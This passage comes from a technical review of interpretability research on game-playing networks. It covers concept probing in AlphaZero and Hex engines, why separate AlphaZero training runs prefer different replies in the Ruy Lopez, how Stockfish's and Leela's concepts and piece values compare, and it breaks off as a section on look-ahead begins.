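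Researchers could separate the two explanations by splitting the positions where White is a queen behind into those where White can recapture and those where White cannot. If the network accounts for the next capture, the probe should overestimate White's chances mainly in the first group. They could also let Stockfish finish the captures before recording its score, which should remove most of the 12 large errors.

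The mate-threat concept gives some further evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead, since recognising a mate threat means considering the opponent's possible replies. Other researchers have used causal interventions to test longer calculations in Leela.

### Does an AlphaZero-style program use its concepts?

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, here 9 × 9. Each player tries to connect two opposite edges with an unbroken chain. They tested whether the network represented a concept and whether the program could play well in positions that call for it.

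The simplest of the nine concepts is the bridge, in which two black pieces don't touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If White fills one of these cells, Black fills the other, so the pieces are as good as connected. Other concepts cover larger patterns of this kind, connections to an edge, and cells that are not worth filling. A "dead" cell, for example, can't affect the result whichever player fills it.

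For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 Hex boards. In the boards without the concept, they scattered the pieces that would have formed it. They also made a scrambled copy of every board, applying the same rearrangement of cells each time. The scrambled boards contain the same information but no longer make sense as Hex. Subtracting a probe's accuracy on the scrambled boards from its accuracy on the real ones measures how much the network has learned about the structure of the game. McGrath and colleagues' control with random targets can't measure this, because random targets have no connection to the position.

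To test whether the program uses each concept, the researchers built 100 boards per concept on which one reply wins and all others lose. On the bridge boards, for example, White plays A, and the program must answer at B to complete its chain before White completes one. The researchers gave the program these boards at 21 checkpoints and recorded which moves the full search and the policy network alone chose.

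By the end of training, the program could use all the connecting patterns to win. It did worse with cells that it should leave empty, and in 25% of those tests it still played a move that couldn't affect the game. The probes also detected these concepts less accurately. Lovering and colleagues point out that such a move may do no harm when the program is winning anyway. Self-play rewards only the result, so it does little to teach a network a human concept that avoids wasted moves without changing who wins.

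They also found that the program started to pass the tests of concept use before the probes started to improve. They infer that search discovers a concept first, and that the network learns it later as it is trained to match the moves search selects. This is plausible, given how AlphaZero trains its policy. But the win is close in many of these positions, so search can find it by calculation, without a concept of a bridge. The results for the policy network alone are better evidence of concept use, and they improved later than those for the full search.

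The network may also have learned something relevant before the probes could detect it. The policy's score for the right move began to stand out from those for other moves well before the policy passed the tests. So the order of events depends partly on the threshold researchers set for counting a concept as learned.

The tests can't fully separate the concepts either. Each test requires the program to stop an opponent who is about to win, so a network with a general rule for that could pass several tests without distinguishing a bridge from a crescent. Like McGrath and colleagues, Lovering and colleagues did not change the activations, so they can't show that the representation their probes found produces the right move.

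In both Hex and chess, concepts that directly restrict the next move may tend to appear closer to the model's output. The Hex probes detected a pattern best in the last layers when it was enough to win at once, and in the middle layers when it had only long-term value. Lovering and colleagues see a similar division in AlphaZero's chess plots, where check is most readable in higher layers and material imbalance in lower ones. But they compared published plots by eye and sorted the chess concepts informally, so the similarity still needs a proper test.

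### Chess on smaller boards

Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, repeated the probing on two small versions of chess that need far less computing power. One has a 4 × 5 board and the other a 6 × 6 board without bishops. They trained a separate network on each version through self-play, with 25,000 games on the smaller board and 200,000 on the larger.

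They probed for four concepts: material advantage, check, an available checkmate in one move, and a threat to the opponent's queen. No archive of human games exists for these boards, so they took positions from games between different checkpoints of their own networks, with some random moves added. This removes human games as a possible source of agreement. In the main study, both the concepts and the positions came from people.

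On the 4 × 5 board, the network represented material advantage first, then a threat to the queen after about 30 of the 100 training rounds, and checkmate in one after about 50. McGrath and colleagues also found that material appears early. Hammersborg and Strümke explain that a program playing almost at random wins more often when it has more pieces, so material is one of the first useful clues to the result.

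Probes could read material advantage and checkmate in one from the 6 × 6 network before any training. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's greater size and to connections, absent from the 4 × 5 network, that pass information from layer to layer largely unchanged. Finding material advantage in the trained 6 × 6 network is therefore poor evidence that it learned the concept through play, which is why the untrained baseline is necessary.

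The most surprising result is that the 4 × 5 network represented check only weakly throughout training, although the 6 × 6 network learned to represent it, as AlphaZero did. The 4 × 5 network still drew almost all its games against itself, and a complete search of the 4 × 5 game shows that perfect play leads to a draw. A program can apparently play this version of chess very well without a clear linear representation of a concept as basic as check.

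Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that the small board is responsible, because the proportion of legal moves is different there. Another possibility is that the network doesn't need to recognise check to avoid illegal moves. In AlphaZero, the surrounding program removes illegal moves from the policy before it chooses one, and the small-board program may do the same. The two small networks also differ in design, size and amount of training, so a fair test would train the same network on both boards, with and without the removal of illegal moves.

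All these studies start from concepts people have named. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) instead searches AlphaZero's activations for concepts that human players lack.

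## Do repeated training runs of AlphaZero turn out alike?

The concept plots in the last section come from a single run of AlphaZero. All runs use the same design, inputs and training method, but each starts from different random weights and makes different random choices during self-play. If two runs learned different concepts, the match between AlphaZero and human chess could be luck, and there would be little reason to expect engines of different designs to agree.

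### Probing a second run

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero again from another random seed and repeated their linear probing. In an appendix, they plot when and where each concept appears in one run, and write that these plots match those from the other run.

They judged the match by eye. Each run has twelve figures of plots, but no number for how closely the runs agree on any concept, so a reader can't tell which concepts repeat best and which differ. That number would be easy to calculate for each concept by averaging the differences between the probe scores in the two runs' plots.

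The distance between the two runs' plots for a concept would need a baseline, because many different concepts have similar plots. The plot for mobility in one run may be as close to the other run's plot for king safety as to its plot for mobility. Unusual plots are a better test. For example, the probe score for threats rises during training and later falls. The same rise and fall in a second run would be hard to explain by a general improvement in play.

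McGrath and colleagues fitted new probes for each network, so even a perfect match between the two runs would not show whether they store king safety in the same directions.

The analysis of the value output covers three seeds, with three samples from each, so the conventional piece values and the early lead of material don't depend on a single run. But samples from the same run are not independent, so confidence intervals that treated all nine as independent would be too narrow.

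### Opposite replies to the same opening

The runs also resemble each other in how widely they spread their first moves. McGrath and colleagues measured this with entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the policy's probability for each move. White has 20 legal first moves, and an untrained network gives them nearly equal probabilities, so the entropy is about log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, the entropy in three runs was 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among 6.8, 7.0 and 8.1 moves.

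However, entropy doesn't depend on which moves a network favours, and these can differ completely between runs. McGrath and colleagues compared four runs after 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, the Ruy Lopez. Black's two main replies are 3...a6, which attacks the bishop, and 3...Nf6, the Berlin defence. The last column of the table covers all moves other than the three listed.

| Training run | 3...Nf6 | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 | All other moves |
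|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% | 5.2% |

Total variation distance turns this into one number for each pair of runs. It adds up the differences between their probabilities and halves the sum:

- **Runs 1 and 2:** ½ (87.3 + 87.2 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 87.4%
- **Runs 1 and 4:** ½ (2.2 + 3.4 + 0.6 + 0.6) = 3.4%

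Turning run 1's policy into run 2's would require moving 87.4% of the probability to a different reply. Runs 2 and 3 are only 3.9% apart, while any two runs with different main moves are at least 81% apart. Grouping all the other moves into one class can hide some disagreement, but those moves have so little probability that the distance between runs 1 and 4 can't exceed 8%.

ChessBase concluded from these figures that there is no "unique" good chess player. But all four runs put most of the probability on the same two replies, 3...Nf6 and 3...a6, which together get between 93.5% and 94.8% in every run. If we count them as a single move, the distance between runs 1 and 2 falls from 87.4% to 0.2%.

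The figures come from the policy alone, so a search could lead AlphaZero to play a different move. McGrath and colleagues found many other lines where preferences varied between runs, but they chose this one for its importance in top-level chess. An average distance over a large sample of positions would show how often such differences occur.

### How nearly equal moves can split the runs

A strong preference can grow out of a tiny difference, because AlphaZero's policy learns from a search that the policy itself guides. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, a DeepMind study that retrained AlphaZero, give the rule for choosing which move to explore next. The search takes the move with the highest value of:

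Q + C · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found so far after the move, and P is the policy's probability for the move. N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and C controls how much the search explores.

Suppose only two moves matter, the policy gives each 50%, and both have the same Q. The search will visit them equally often, and the policy will stay at 50%. Now suppose 3...a6 happens to look better by 0.02 in one run, on a scale where a loss is −1 and a win is +1. With 800 simulations and C = 1.25, the search gives 3...a6 about 61% of the visits, and training then moves the policy towards 61%. If the policy catches up after each search and the small advantage persists, the next search gives 3...a6 about 70% of the visits, and the one after that 78%. In another run, 3...Nf6 might get the same small advantage and become just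 as dominant.

The training data can then help preserve the preference. A network that underrates a move rarely plays it, so it gathers few games that could correct the mistake. If it overrates a move, it plays the move often and the results correct the error. AlphaZero also trains on only the latest million positions from self-play, so games from before the preference developed soon drop out of the training data.

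AlphaZero still plays the rejected move sometimes, because it chooses the first 30 moves of each training game partly at random. If the move gets 5.5% of the visits and AlphaZero samples in proportion to them, it will play the move in about one in 18 games that reach this position. AlphaZero should therefore return to the rejected move if it is much better than the alternative, but may not if the two are nearly equal in strength.

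This mechanism could produce the split even if the runs learned the same concepts, although no experiment has shown that it did so here. McGrath and colleagues found that the preference formed quickly and early, which fits this mechanism. In the run they followed in detail, the Berlin became the preferred defence after around 100,000 of the million training steps.

They also argue that the split supports many players' view that neither reply is clearly better. But that view is part of the explanation for the split, so it needs separate evidence. Human opinion is not a very stable guide here, since players long considered the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it at the top level.

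A good first step would be to compare the two networks' value outputs after each reply. If run 1's values for the replies differ by only 0.02, its 89.2% for 3...a6 could reflect little more than a choice between nearly equal moves. If they differ by 0.2 and run 2's values are equal, the two networks evaluate the same positions differently.

Researchers would then have to find out whether a concept is responsible. In a main line of the Berlin, the players exchange queens early and Black loses the right to castle, so run 1 might give more weight to king safety. Researchers could look for such a difference by fitting each run's value estimates to the same concepts, on the same positions from both lines. To test whether king safety is the cause, they could weaken its signal in run 1's activations and check whether run 1's value for the Berlin rises towards run 2's.

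Another experiment could train run 1 further on games that start from the Berlin. If its preference for 3...a6 faded while its concepts stayed the same, that would suggest that the original split came mainly from which games each run had played.

### Five centuries of human openings

McGrath and colleagues also compared AlphaZero's development with recorded human games. All three AlphaZero runs narrowed their choice of first move from 20 moves to the equivalent of seven or eight, while people widened theirs over the centuries. From 1400 to 1800, people opened with 1.e4 so often that the entropy of their first moves was only 0.33 bits, the same as choosing among about 1.3 equally likely moves. By the end of the twentieth century, as 1.d4, 1.c4 and 1.Nf3 gained ground, the entropy in top-level play had reached 1.87 bits, or about 3.7 moves.

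Part of this contrast comes from the starting points. An untrained network gives every first move about the same probability, so its entropy almost had to fall. The earliest recorded human games come from people who already knew the rules, the value of the pieces and at least one good first move. McGrath and colleagues similarly note that the historical record reflects the collective knowledge of fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's includes its time as a beginner.

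The human figures also combine many players, which can make a group look more varied than its members. The four AlphaZero runs show how large this effect can be. In the Ruy Lopez, their policies have an average entropy of 0.63 bits if we count the unlisted moves as one class, while an equal mixture of the four has an entropy of 1.30 bits.

Combining players should therefore raise the human entropy, yet each AlphaZero run spreads its first moves more widely than all the top players together. This doesn't necessarily mean that AlphaZero understands more openings, because its policy learns from quick games with added randomness, which is why McGrath and colleagues warn against reading too much into its eventual preference for 1.d4.

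The order in which AlphaZero learns is easier to interpret than the entropy. It learns good openings between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, after material and mobility have begun to affect its value output. During that period, the combined probability its policy gives to the four most popular human replies to 1.e4 (1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6) rises from 20% to 80%. McGrath and colleagues report similarly rapid gains in opening knowledge across several seeds.

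They suggest that the network needs concepts such as material and mobility before it can recognise a good opening. The timing is consistent with this, but a general improvement in the network at that stage could also produce both changes. Human history can't show which explanation is right, because there is no comparable record of people choosing openings before they knew what the pieces were worth.

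### Players trained to differ

Zahavy and colleagues deliberately trained AlphaZero players to differ, unlike McGrath and colleagues, whose runs differed by chance. They used one network to play as a team of ten, with extra input grids indicating which player's moves to produce. Player 0 learned only from game results. The other nine also received a reward for reaching positions unlike those of their most similar teammate.

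To calculate this reward, the researchers described each player by an average board ψ, which records how often each piece stands on each square and how long the player keeps the right to castle. If player j is the closest teammate to player i, then player i's reward for reaching a position φ is:

r = (1 − (d/ℓ)³) · φ · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

Here d is the distance between the two average boards and ℓ is the distance the researchers want. When the players are closer than ℓ, the reward favours positions typical of player i and untypical of player j. When they are farther apart than ℓ, the reward changes sign and pulls them back together. At exactly ℓ the reward is zero, so player i can concentrate on winning.

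The players developed different habits. Player 5 often put its bishop on g2, while player 3 castled late and sometimes on the queenside. Across 3,233 opening positions, the players together chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position when each used 400 simulations, the number used in training. Deeper search, with 100,000 simulations, reduced the average to 1.65. With one simulation, when the choice depends almost entirely on the raw policy, the average was only 1.26. The players' raw policies therefore usually agreed, perhaps because the players shared nearly all of their network.

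The players also had different strengths. In matches starting from 74 openings, player 0 was 30 Elo points stronger than an ordinary AlphaZero with the same training budget. When the researchers chose the player for each opening based on results in other games, the advantage rose to 50 points. All the players did about equally well in one line of the French defence, but player 0 was strong in a Benoni line and weaker than the others in the Blumenfeld.

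Zahavy and colleagues then gave the players puzzles, with up to 100 million simulations per position. The "chosen player" column shows results for a rule that picks one player based on the search results, without access to the solution. In the last column, a puzzle counts as solved if any of the ten players found the answer.

| Puzzle set | Ordinary AlphaZero | Player 0 | Chosen player | Any player |
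|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic tests (1,088) | 97.0% | 96.8% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| Lichess (560) | 93.7% | 96.1% | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Hard Talkchess (200) | 66.0% | 68.4% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| Penrose (53) | 45.3% | 50.3% | 49.7% | 54.7% |
| Challenge (15) | 30.0% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 53.3% |

On the Hard Talkchess set, which computer-chess enthusiasts collected, other players solved about 32 of the 200 puzzles that player 0 missed. Ten attempts would solve more puzzles than one even if all ten players were identical, because the search is partly random. To account for this, the researchers used a smaller version of the system on the Lichess puzzles and gave player 0 as many searches as a team of different players. The team still solved more, so the differences between players contributed to the result.

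A player may solve a puzzle that a teammate misses without having an extra concept. Its policy may just direct the search to the right move sooner. The information needed to solve the puzzle may be present in both players' activations, as it often was when Maia-2 predicted a weak player's blunder. Zahavy and colleagues measured moves and evaluations, not activations. Because the players share their weights, researchers could copy activations from a successful player into player 0 to find the layer, if any, at which player 0 begins to prefer the solution.

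Zahavy and colleagues also trained three standard AlphaZero networks from different seeds and treated them as a team. The team solved more puzzles than the first network alone on all five puzzle sets. This suggests that separate runs fail on partly different puzzles, but the researchers don't report the matching control, in which one network searches three times.

The paper's clearest evidence on where blind spots come from is an experiment that changed the training games. The Penrose set consists largely of blocked positions and fortresses, in which the weaker side can draw because the opponent can't break through. An ordinary AlphaZero judged 3.6% of them correctly. A version that began half its self-play games from the Penrose and Challenge puzzles, without seeing any solutions, judged 96.2% correctly. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper an ordinary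 AlphaZero with the same training setup scores 40.9% on this set, perhaps under a more lenient scoring threshold. Either way, the same design learned to handle these positions once its training games included them.

What AlphaZero learned didn't transfer far beyond familiar positions. After training on 36 randomly chosen Penrose puzzles, it judged 15 of the other 17 correctly, but many of those were variations on positions it had practised. When the researchers instead held out one of Penrose's original positions and all its variations, it got only 2 of 17 right. A network with a general concept of a fortress should have done better, though the held-out family may have been harder.

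## Do engines of different design share the same concepts?

Even AlphaZero runs with the same design can prefer different replies to the same opening, so engines of different designs are unlikely to agree on everything. They may still share concepts, but the available studies compare different things. Some use probes to look for concepts, others compare evaluations or predicted moves, and the fewest compare the activations themselves.

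### Six strategic concepts in a transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. The transformer learned from positions annotated by Stockfish, so any human concept it represents may have come from Stockfish, whose evaluation originated in formulas people wrote.

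Lomasov and colleagues took six concepts from the Strategic Test Suite, a set of 1,500 positions that experts sorted by theme. The six included knight outposts (squares where enemy pawns can't easily drive a knight away) and control of the centre. They trained probes on activations from layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer network to distinguish positions with a theme from positions without it.

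Accuracy fell with depth. Compared with 50% for guessing, logistic regression, a linear probe, scored about 70% to 85% in layers 2 to 5 and 50% to 65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that early layers represent positions much as people do, and that representations become more "alien" in deeper layers.

They also tested the probes on Chess960, a form of chess in which the pieces behind the pawns start in shuffled order, so memorised openings don't help. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. The table shows how well probes trained on ordinary chess did on each kind of position. The "concept vector" is another linear method, which looks for a few activations that rank positions with the concept above those without it.

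| Concept | Concept vector, ordinary chess | Concept vector, Chess960 | Logistic regression, ordinary chess | Logistic regression, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
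| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 72.9% | 63.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 72.6% |
| Average | 82.1% | 73.9% | 76.5% | 69.3% |

The averages fall by only seven or eight percentage points, though Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10–20% and take it as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns. Since guessing gives 50%, both methods keep about three quarters of their advantage over it, which suggests that much of what the probes detect doesn't depend on the usual starting position.

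The cause of the drop is also unclear, because the labels changed along with the positions. The Chess960 experts may have defined an outpost slightly differently from the people who compiled the original test suite. Having the same experts label positions from ordinary games would separate the two effects. The samples are also small. With 40 positive positions and an accuracy near 74%, the standard error for those positions is about seven percentage points, as large as many of the drops in the table.

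Probes trained only on Chess960 did even worse, averaging 72.0% for the concept vector and 65.3% for logistic regression. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that these positions are harder for the network to represent. A simpler explanation is that each probe had to fit 1,024 weights to about 32 positive examples, once a fifth of the positions were set aside for testing.

### What a falling probe score can mean

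The decline with depth may be due more to which activations the probes read than to how the network represents chess. The network receives the position as a string of characters, followed by a candidate move. Each layer has 79 tokens with 1,024 activations each, but both linear methods read only the token for the chosen move. McGrath and colleagues' probes read every activation in a layer of AlphaZero.

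At layer 2, the move's token probably still contains much of its original input, which is the move itself. The move alone could be enough to identify several of the themes. The test suite checks whether an engine finds a suitable move, so a b-pawn push, for example, makes the theme more likely to be the advance of the a, b or c pawns than an open diagonal. By layer 15, the same token has to help determine how good the move is, and the network may no longer need to keep the move in a readable form there. Accuracy would then fall even if the network had never represented the theme as a property of the position. Probing the raw move token and an untrained network would test this explanation, but Lomasov and colleagues report neither control.

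A third probe, which reads all 79 tokens, also became less accurate with depth. It averaged only 62.5% on ordinary chess, 14 percentage points below logistic regression. In principle, this probe can reproduce logistic regression by ignoring every token except the move's, so its lower score means that training missed a better solution. Its failure in the deeper layers is therefore only weak evidence that the information is missing there.

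A network may also discard a concept after using it. AlphaZero may do this with material imbalance, which probes can read from its early layers but not its last. Even if a late layer no longer represents an outpost, it could still be finishing a calculation that used that concept.

The information can also be present in a form that a linear probe can't read. Pálsson and Björnsson showed this in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstructs it. During training, linear probes became worse at detecting from the 32 numbers whether White had a queen. Yet the reconstructed board showed the queen more reliably, so the information must have passed through those numbers. A small neural network used as a probe tracked this improvement much better.

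The transformer's layers are far less compressed than those 32 numbers, so the same thing may not have happened there. But the experiment shows that a falling linear-probe score is not enough to conclude that a network has lost a concept, let alone replaced it with one people wouldn't recognise.

A high probe score can also mislead, because it doesn't measure how much a concept affects a network's results. Pálsson and Björnsson trained networks of Stockfish's design on data generated by Leela, each time leaving out positions with one concept. Each restricted network then played 9,000 games against one trained on all the positions. Leaving out positions where only one side had the bishop pair lowered a network's strength by 21.7 Elo points, compared with 10.0 for the equivalent knight-pair positions. Yet probes detected the two concepts almost equally well in the unrestricted network.

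Across the six concepts in this experiment, linear-probe accuracy correlated at 0.69 with the loss in Elo. With so few concepts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to almost 1. The drop in a probe's accuracy when the concept was missing from training was a better predictor. For the neural-network probe, that drop correlated at 0.92 with the loss in Elo. Comparing engines by probe accuracy alone therefore risks mistaking a concept that both can represent for one that is equally useful to both.

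### Stockfish's network and the formula it replaced

For several years, Stockfish contained both a neural evaluation and the older hand-written one, so researchers could compare them on the same positions. Pálsson and Björnsson did this in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023). Pálsson summarises the results in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024).

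A weighted sum of the hand-written concepts explained about 50% of the variation in the network's evaluations. Pálsson and Björnsson calculated Shapley values to find out which concepts mattered most. These values divide a prediction among its inputs by averaging the effect of adding each input over different orders of adding them.

The values for the hand-written evaluation add up to 1.000, but those for the network add up to only 0.749. Dividing each value by its total gives a fairer comparison:

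| Concept | Share in the hand-written evaluation | Share in the neural evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 57.3% | 55.0% |
| Winnable (how easily the side ahead could win) | 14.7% | 25.0% |
| Passed pawns | 4.5% | 7.3% |
| Imbalance | 7.6% | 5.3% |
| Mobility | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| King safety | 8.6% | 2.5% |
| Threats | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Space | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Material has nearly the same share in the hand-written evaluation and the network's. The two differ most clearly on king safety, whose share is more than three times as large in the hand-written evaluation. Probes of the network's first hidden layer gave similar results, with the highest accuracy for material and the lowest for threats and king safety.

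Stockfish's king-safety formula does little to help a linear model predict the network's score, but the network may still consider king safety. Pálsson shows two positions where the formula favours the attacker because the defender's king is exposed, while the network correctly gives the defender a slight advantage.

The agreement over material is weak evidence that the two evaluations developed the same concept independently, because the hand-written one helped produce the first network's training labels. The disagreement over king safety is more informative, since the network departed from the hand-written evaluation there. It is not known whether that change came from search, Leela's evaluations or the network's design.

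### Stockfish's concepts in AlphaZero and Leela

McGrath and colleagues tested AlphaZero for many of the same concepts, using the formulas from Stockfish 8. Material was important in both networks. Threats became harder to read from AlphaZero's network during training, and they were among the hardest concepts to read from Stockfish's network.

Stockfish's network, like AlphaZero's, may use something more accurate than the simple formula. In one of Pálsson's examples, Stockfish's network rates the position as better for White because a knight can fork the king and a rook on the next move, whereas the hand-written evaluation needs search to find the fork. The probe's errors on queen captures suggest that AlphaZero's network does something similar.

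Stockfish's network could have learned this by predicting search results, and AlphaZero's by compensating for a search that can stop in the middle of an exchange. The similarity would be striking given that the training methods are quite different, but the evidence is a few positions that researchers selected because the evaluations disagreed.

AlphaZero's and Stockfish's networks seem to differ in how much king safety affects their evaluations. In the model of AlphaZero's value, the weight on king safety rose substantially during training, while king safety's share in Stockfish's neural evaluation was small. But the two studies used different versions of the formula, different positions and different statistical models. The positions matter because probes read king safety from Stockfish's network more accurately when the board had more pieces than most endgames do. A fair comparison would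 fit the same model to both networks' evaluations of the same positions.

The scores for overall agreement are not comparable either. The r² above 0.75 for AlphaZero measures how much of Stockfish 8's total score a probe can recover from AlphaZero's activations, while the 50% for Stockfish's network measures how much of that network's own evaluation the old concepts can explain. AlphaZero could score high on the first measure and low on the second if its activations contained Stockfish's formula along with much other information.

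*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies Stockfish 8's concepts to Leela in another way, by calculating how much the moves each layer favours would change the value of each concept. For example, if a layer gives 60% to a move that raises mobility by 10 and 40% to one that lowers it by 5, the expected change is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. This measures the layer's preference for mobility rather than whether a probe can read mobility from the activations. Studies of AlphaZero, Leela and Stockfish therefore share a list of concepts but don't yet measure them in the same way.

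### Do the networks learn the same piece values?

Piece values look easier to compare because everyone can express them in pawns. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) lists several sets of values, including those DeepMind derived from AlphaZero in 2020 by relating piece counts to predicted results.

| Source | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional values, from the 18th century | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
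| Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, 2022, with queens on the board | 1 | 3.25 | 3.5 | 5 | 9.75 |
| AlphaZero, 2020 | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |

AlphaZero's piece values are close to those of human players, and the bishop is worth slightly more than the knight, as in Kaufman's values. Pálsson used a similar method on Stockfish and found that the other pieces were worth fewer pawns in its neural evaluation than in its hand-written one. He infers that the network gives more weight to other factors, such as where the pieces stand. But a higher value for pawns would produce the same result, because each figure is divided by the pawn's weight. A higher pawn value would also fit the larger share of passed pawns in the network's evaluation.

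Even for a single engine, the answer can depend on the method. *PAWN* defines a piece's value as the change in Stockfish 17's evaluation when that piece is removed from the board, and trains a network to predict these changes. In one position, the network predicted a value of 4.53 pawns for a black bishop on g7, because White's pawns blocked its diagonal. In another, it predicted 9.50 pawns for a bishop on the same square that supported an attack.

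A simpler model that used only the piece's type, colour and square predicted 5.39 pawns for both bishops. That is still well above the usual value of about three, perhaps because removing a bishop gives its owner nothing in return. In real games, a player who is a bishop down may have sacrificed it for an attack or won some pawns for it, so a model fitted to piece counts will give the bishop a lower value. Comparing AlphaZero's 3.33 with Stockfish's 5.39 would therefore mix a difference between the engines with a difference in how piece value is defined.

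The retraining experiment by Pálsson and Björnsson avoids this problem by using one method and one network design throughout. When they left out positions where only one side had a queen, the network's value for a queen fell by about half a pawn. When they left out positions where only one side had the bishop pair, the network undervalued the second bishop. The rules of chess stayed the same, so these differences came from the training data. Networks can learn familiar piece values, but the exact numbers also depend on the positions used in training.

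### Replacing Stockfish's scores with Leela's

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tests whether Stockfish and Leela are similarly useful for predicting the moves of very strong human players. The system starts with the 16 moves to which Maia-3 assigns the highest probabilities. An engine scores each move, and a small network uses the scores to adjust Maia-3's probabilities.

Carlson trained three versions of the model on the same games with the same random seeds. One received no engine scores, one received Stockfish's and one received Leela's. The table shows how much the scores reduced the prediction error, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the move the player chose.

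| Rating of the player to move | Improvement with Stockfish | Improvement with Leela |
|---|---|---|
| 2800–2900 | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2900–3000 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 3000 and above | 9.6% | 6.6% |
| All players from 2800 | 3.4% | 3.3% |

The overall improvements are almost identical, although Stockfish and Leela use very different searches and networks. Carlson attributes Stockfish's advantage at the highest ratings to Leela's limit of 800 positions per search, which made Leela's search much weaker.

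*Matilda* is designed to let a user switch engines without retraining, but Carlson trained a separate version for each engine, so this experiment didn't test such a switch. The experiment shows that a small network can learn to use either engine's scores equally well. The engines could still disagree in many positions and help with different moves.

The scores also say nothing about the engines' representations. For each move, the small network receives only five items from the engine:

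- whether the engine scored the move
- its score
- how much worse it is than the engine's best move
- its rank
- whether it is the best move

Search could lead two engines to the same five numbers even if their networks initially disagreed. Carlson's result is therefore good evidence that the engines' outputs are interchangeable for this task, but it gives no evidence about whether the engines share the same concepts.

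In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) found that Leela and Stockfish both sometimes give different evaluations to equivalent positions, which makes their scores hard to compare directly. They generated 200,000 positions without pawns or castling rights, where rotating or reflecting the board does not change the result. In 20.2% of them, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.05 on its scale from −1 to 1, even with a search of 400 positions. A gap of that size between Leela and Stockfish may therefore be no larger than the gap between Leela's own evaluations of the same position before and after it is rotated or reflected.

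Swapping the colours and the side to move changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of positions. Leela's input presents the board from the side of the player to move, so most of this consistency comes from its design. Fluri and colleagues warn that differences in Leela's evaluations are not directly comparable with differences in Stockfish's, even when both are converted to the same scale.

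### One design trained for strength and for human moves

Maia-3 and Leela-CF, the newest version of Leela, are a better starting point for comparing activations because both use the Chessformer design. Monroe and colleagues trained Leela-CF on self-play games and Maia-3 on human games.

Maia-3 and Leela-CF each did better than earlier networks at their own tasks. Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of human moves, compared with 55.9% for Allie, which has more than four times as many parameters and used search. Leela-CF, playing without search, was about 280 Elo points stronger than an older convolutional Leela network of almost the same size.

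Part of the gain in each case came from a component that uses a summary of the whole position to adjust how strongly each square draws on the others. In smaller test networks, replacing a standard method for encoding the squares' positions with this component raised the accuracy of human move prediction from 54.7% to 55.4% and added 83 Elo points of playing strength. Both tasks apparently benefit from an easier way to represent how pieces move across the board, but the two networks could still learn different concepts.

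Monroe and colleagues also looked inside the networks, mostly Maia-3. They trained a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input through a list of features. Many of Maia-3's features responded to forks, pins and other familiar tactics, and activated most strongly on the squares involved. For Leela-CF, they show an attention head that follows many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mainly king moves late in the game. They didn't look for Maia-3's features in Leela-CF, so there is not yet a comparison of the concepts the two networks learned with their shared design.

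Chessformer networks trained on games played by convolutional Leela networks became virtually as strong as those trained on games played by other Chessformers. This suggests that the design of the network that generates the training games matters little for strength, but equally strong networks may still represent positions differently.

None of these studies measures the similarity of activations between Leela, Maia, Stockfish and AlphaZero. The smaller Chessformer networks, one built to predict human moves and the other for strength, would make a good first pair. Both have eight layers with 256 activations per square, so researchers could give them the same positions and compare each layer using a measure such as CKA. They would need to repeat the comparison at several player ratings, because Maia-3's computation changes with the rating it receives. As with the Othello networks, training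 each network again with a different seed and testing untrained copies would provide the missing baselines.

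## Do chess networks look ahead, and is the mechanism common to them?

Two networks can represent the current position in the same way and still choose their moves differently. Given a chance to sacrifice a knight, one might work out that the forced recapture allows checkmate, while the other might recognise an arrangement of pieces in which such sacrifices usually succeed. The first network is looking ahead, meaning that it uses information about moves beyond the next one within a single forward pass.

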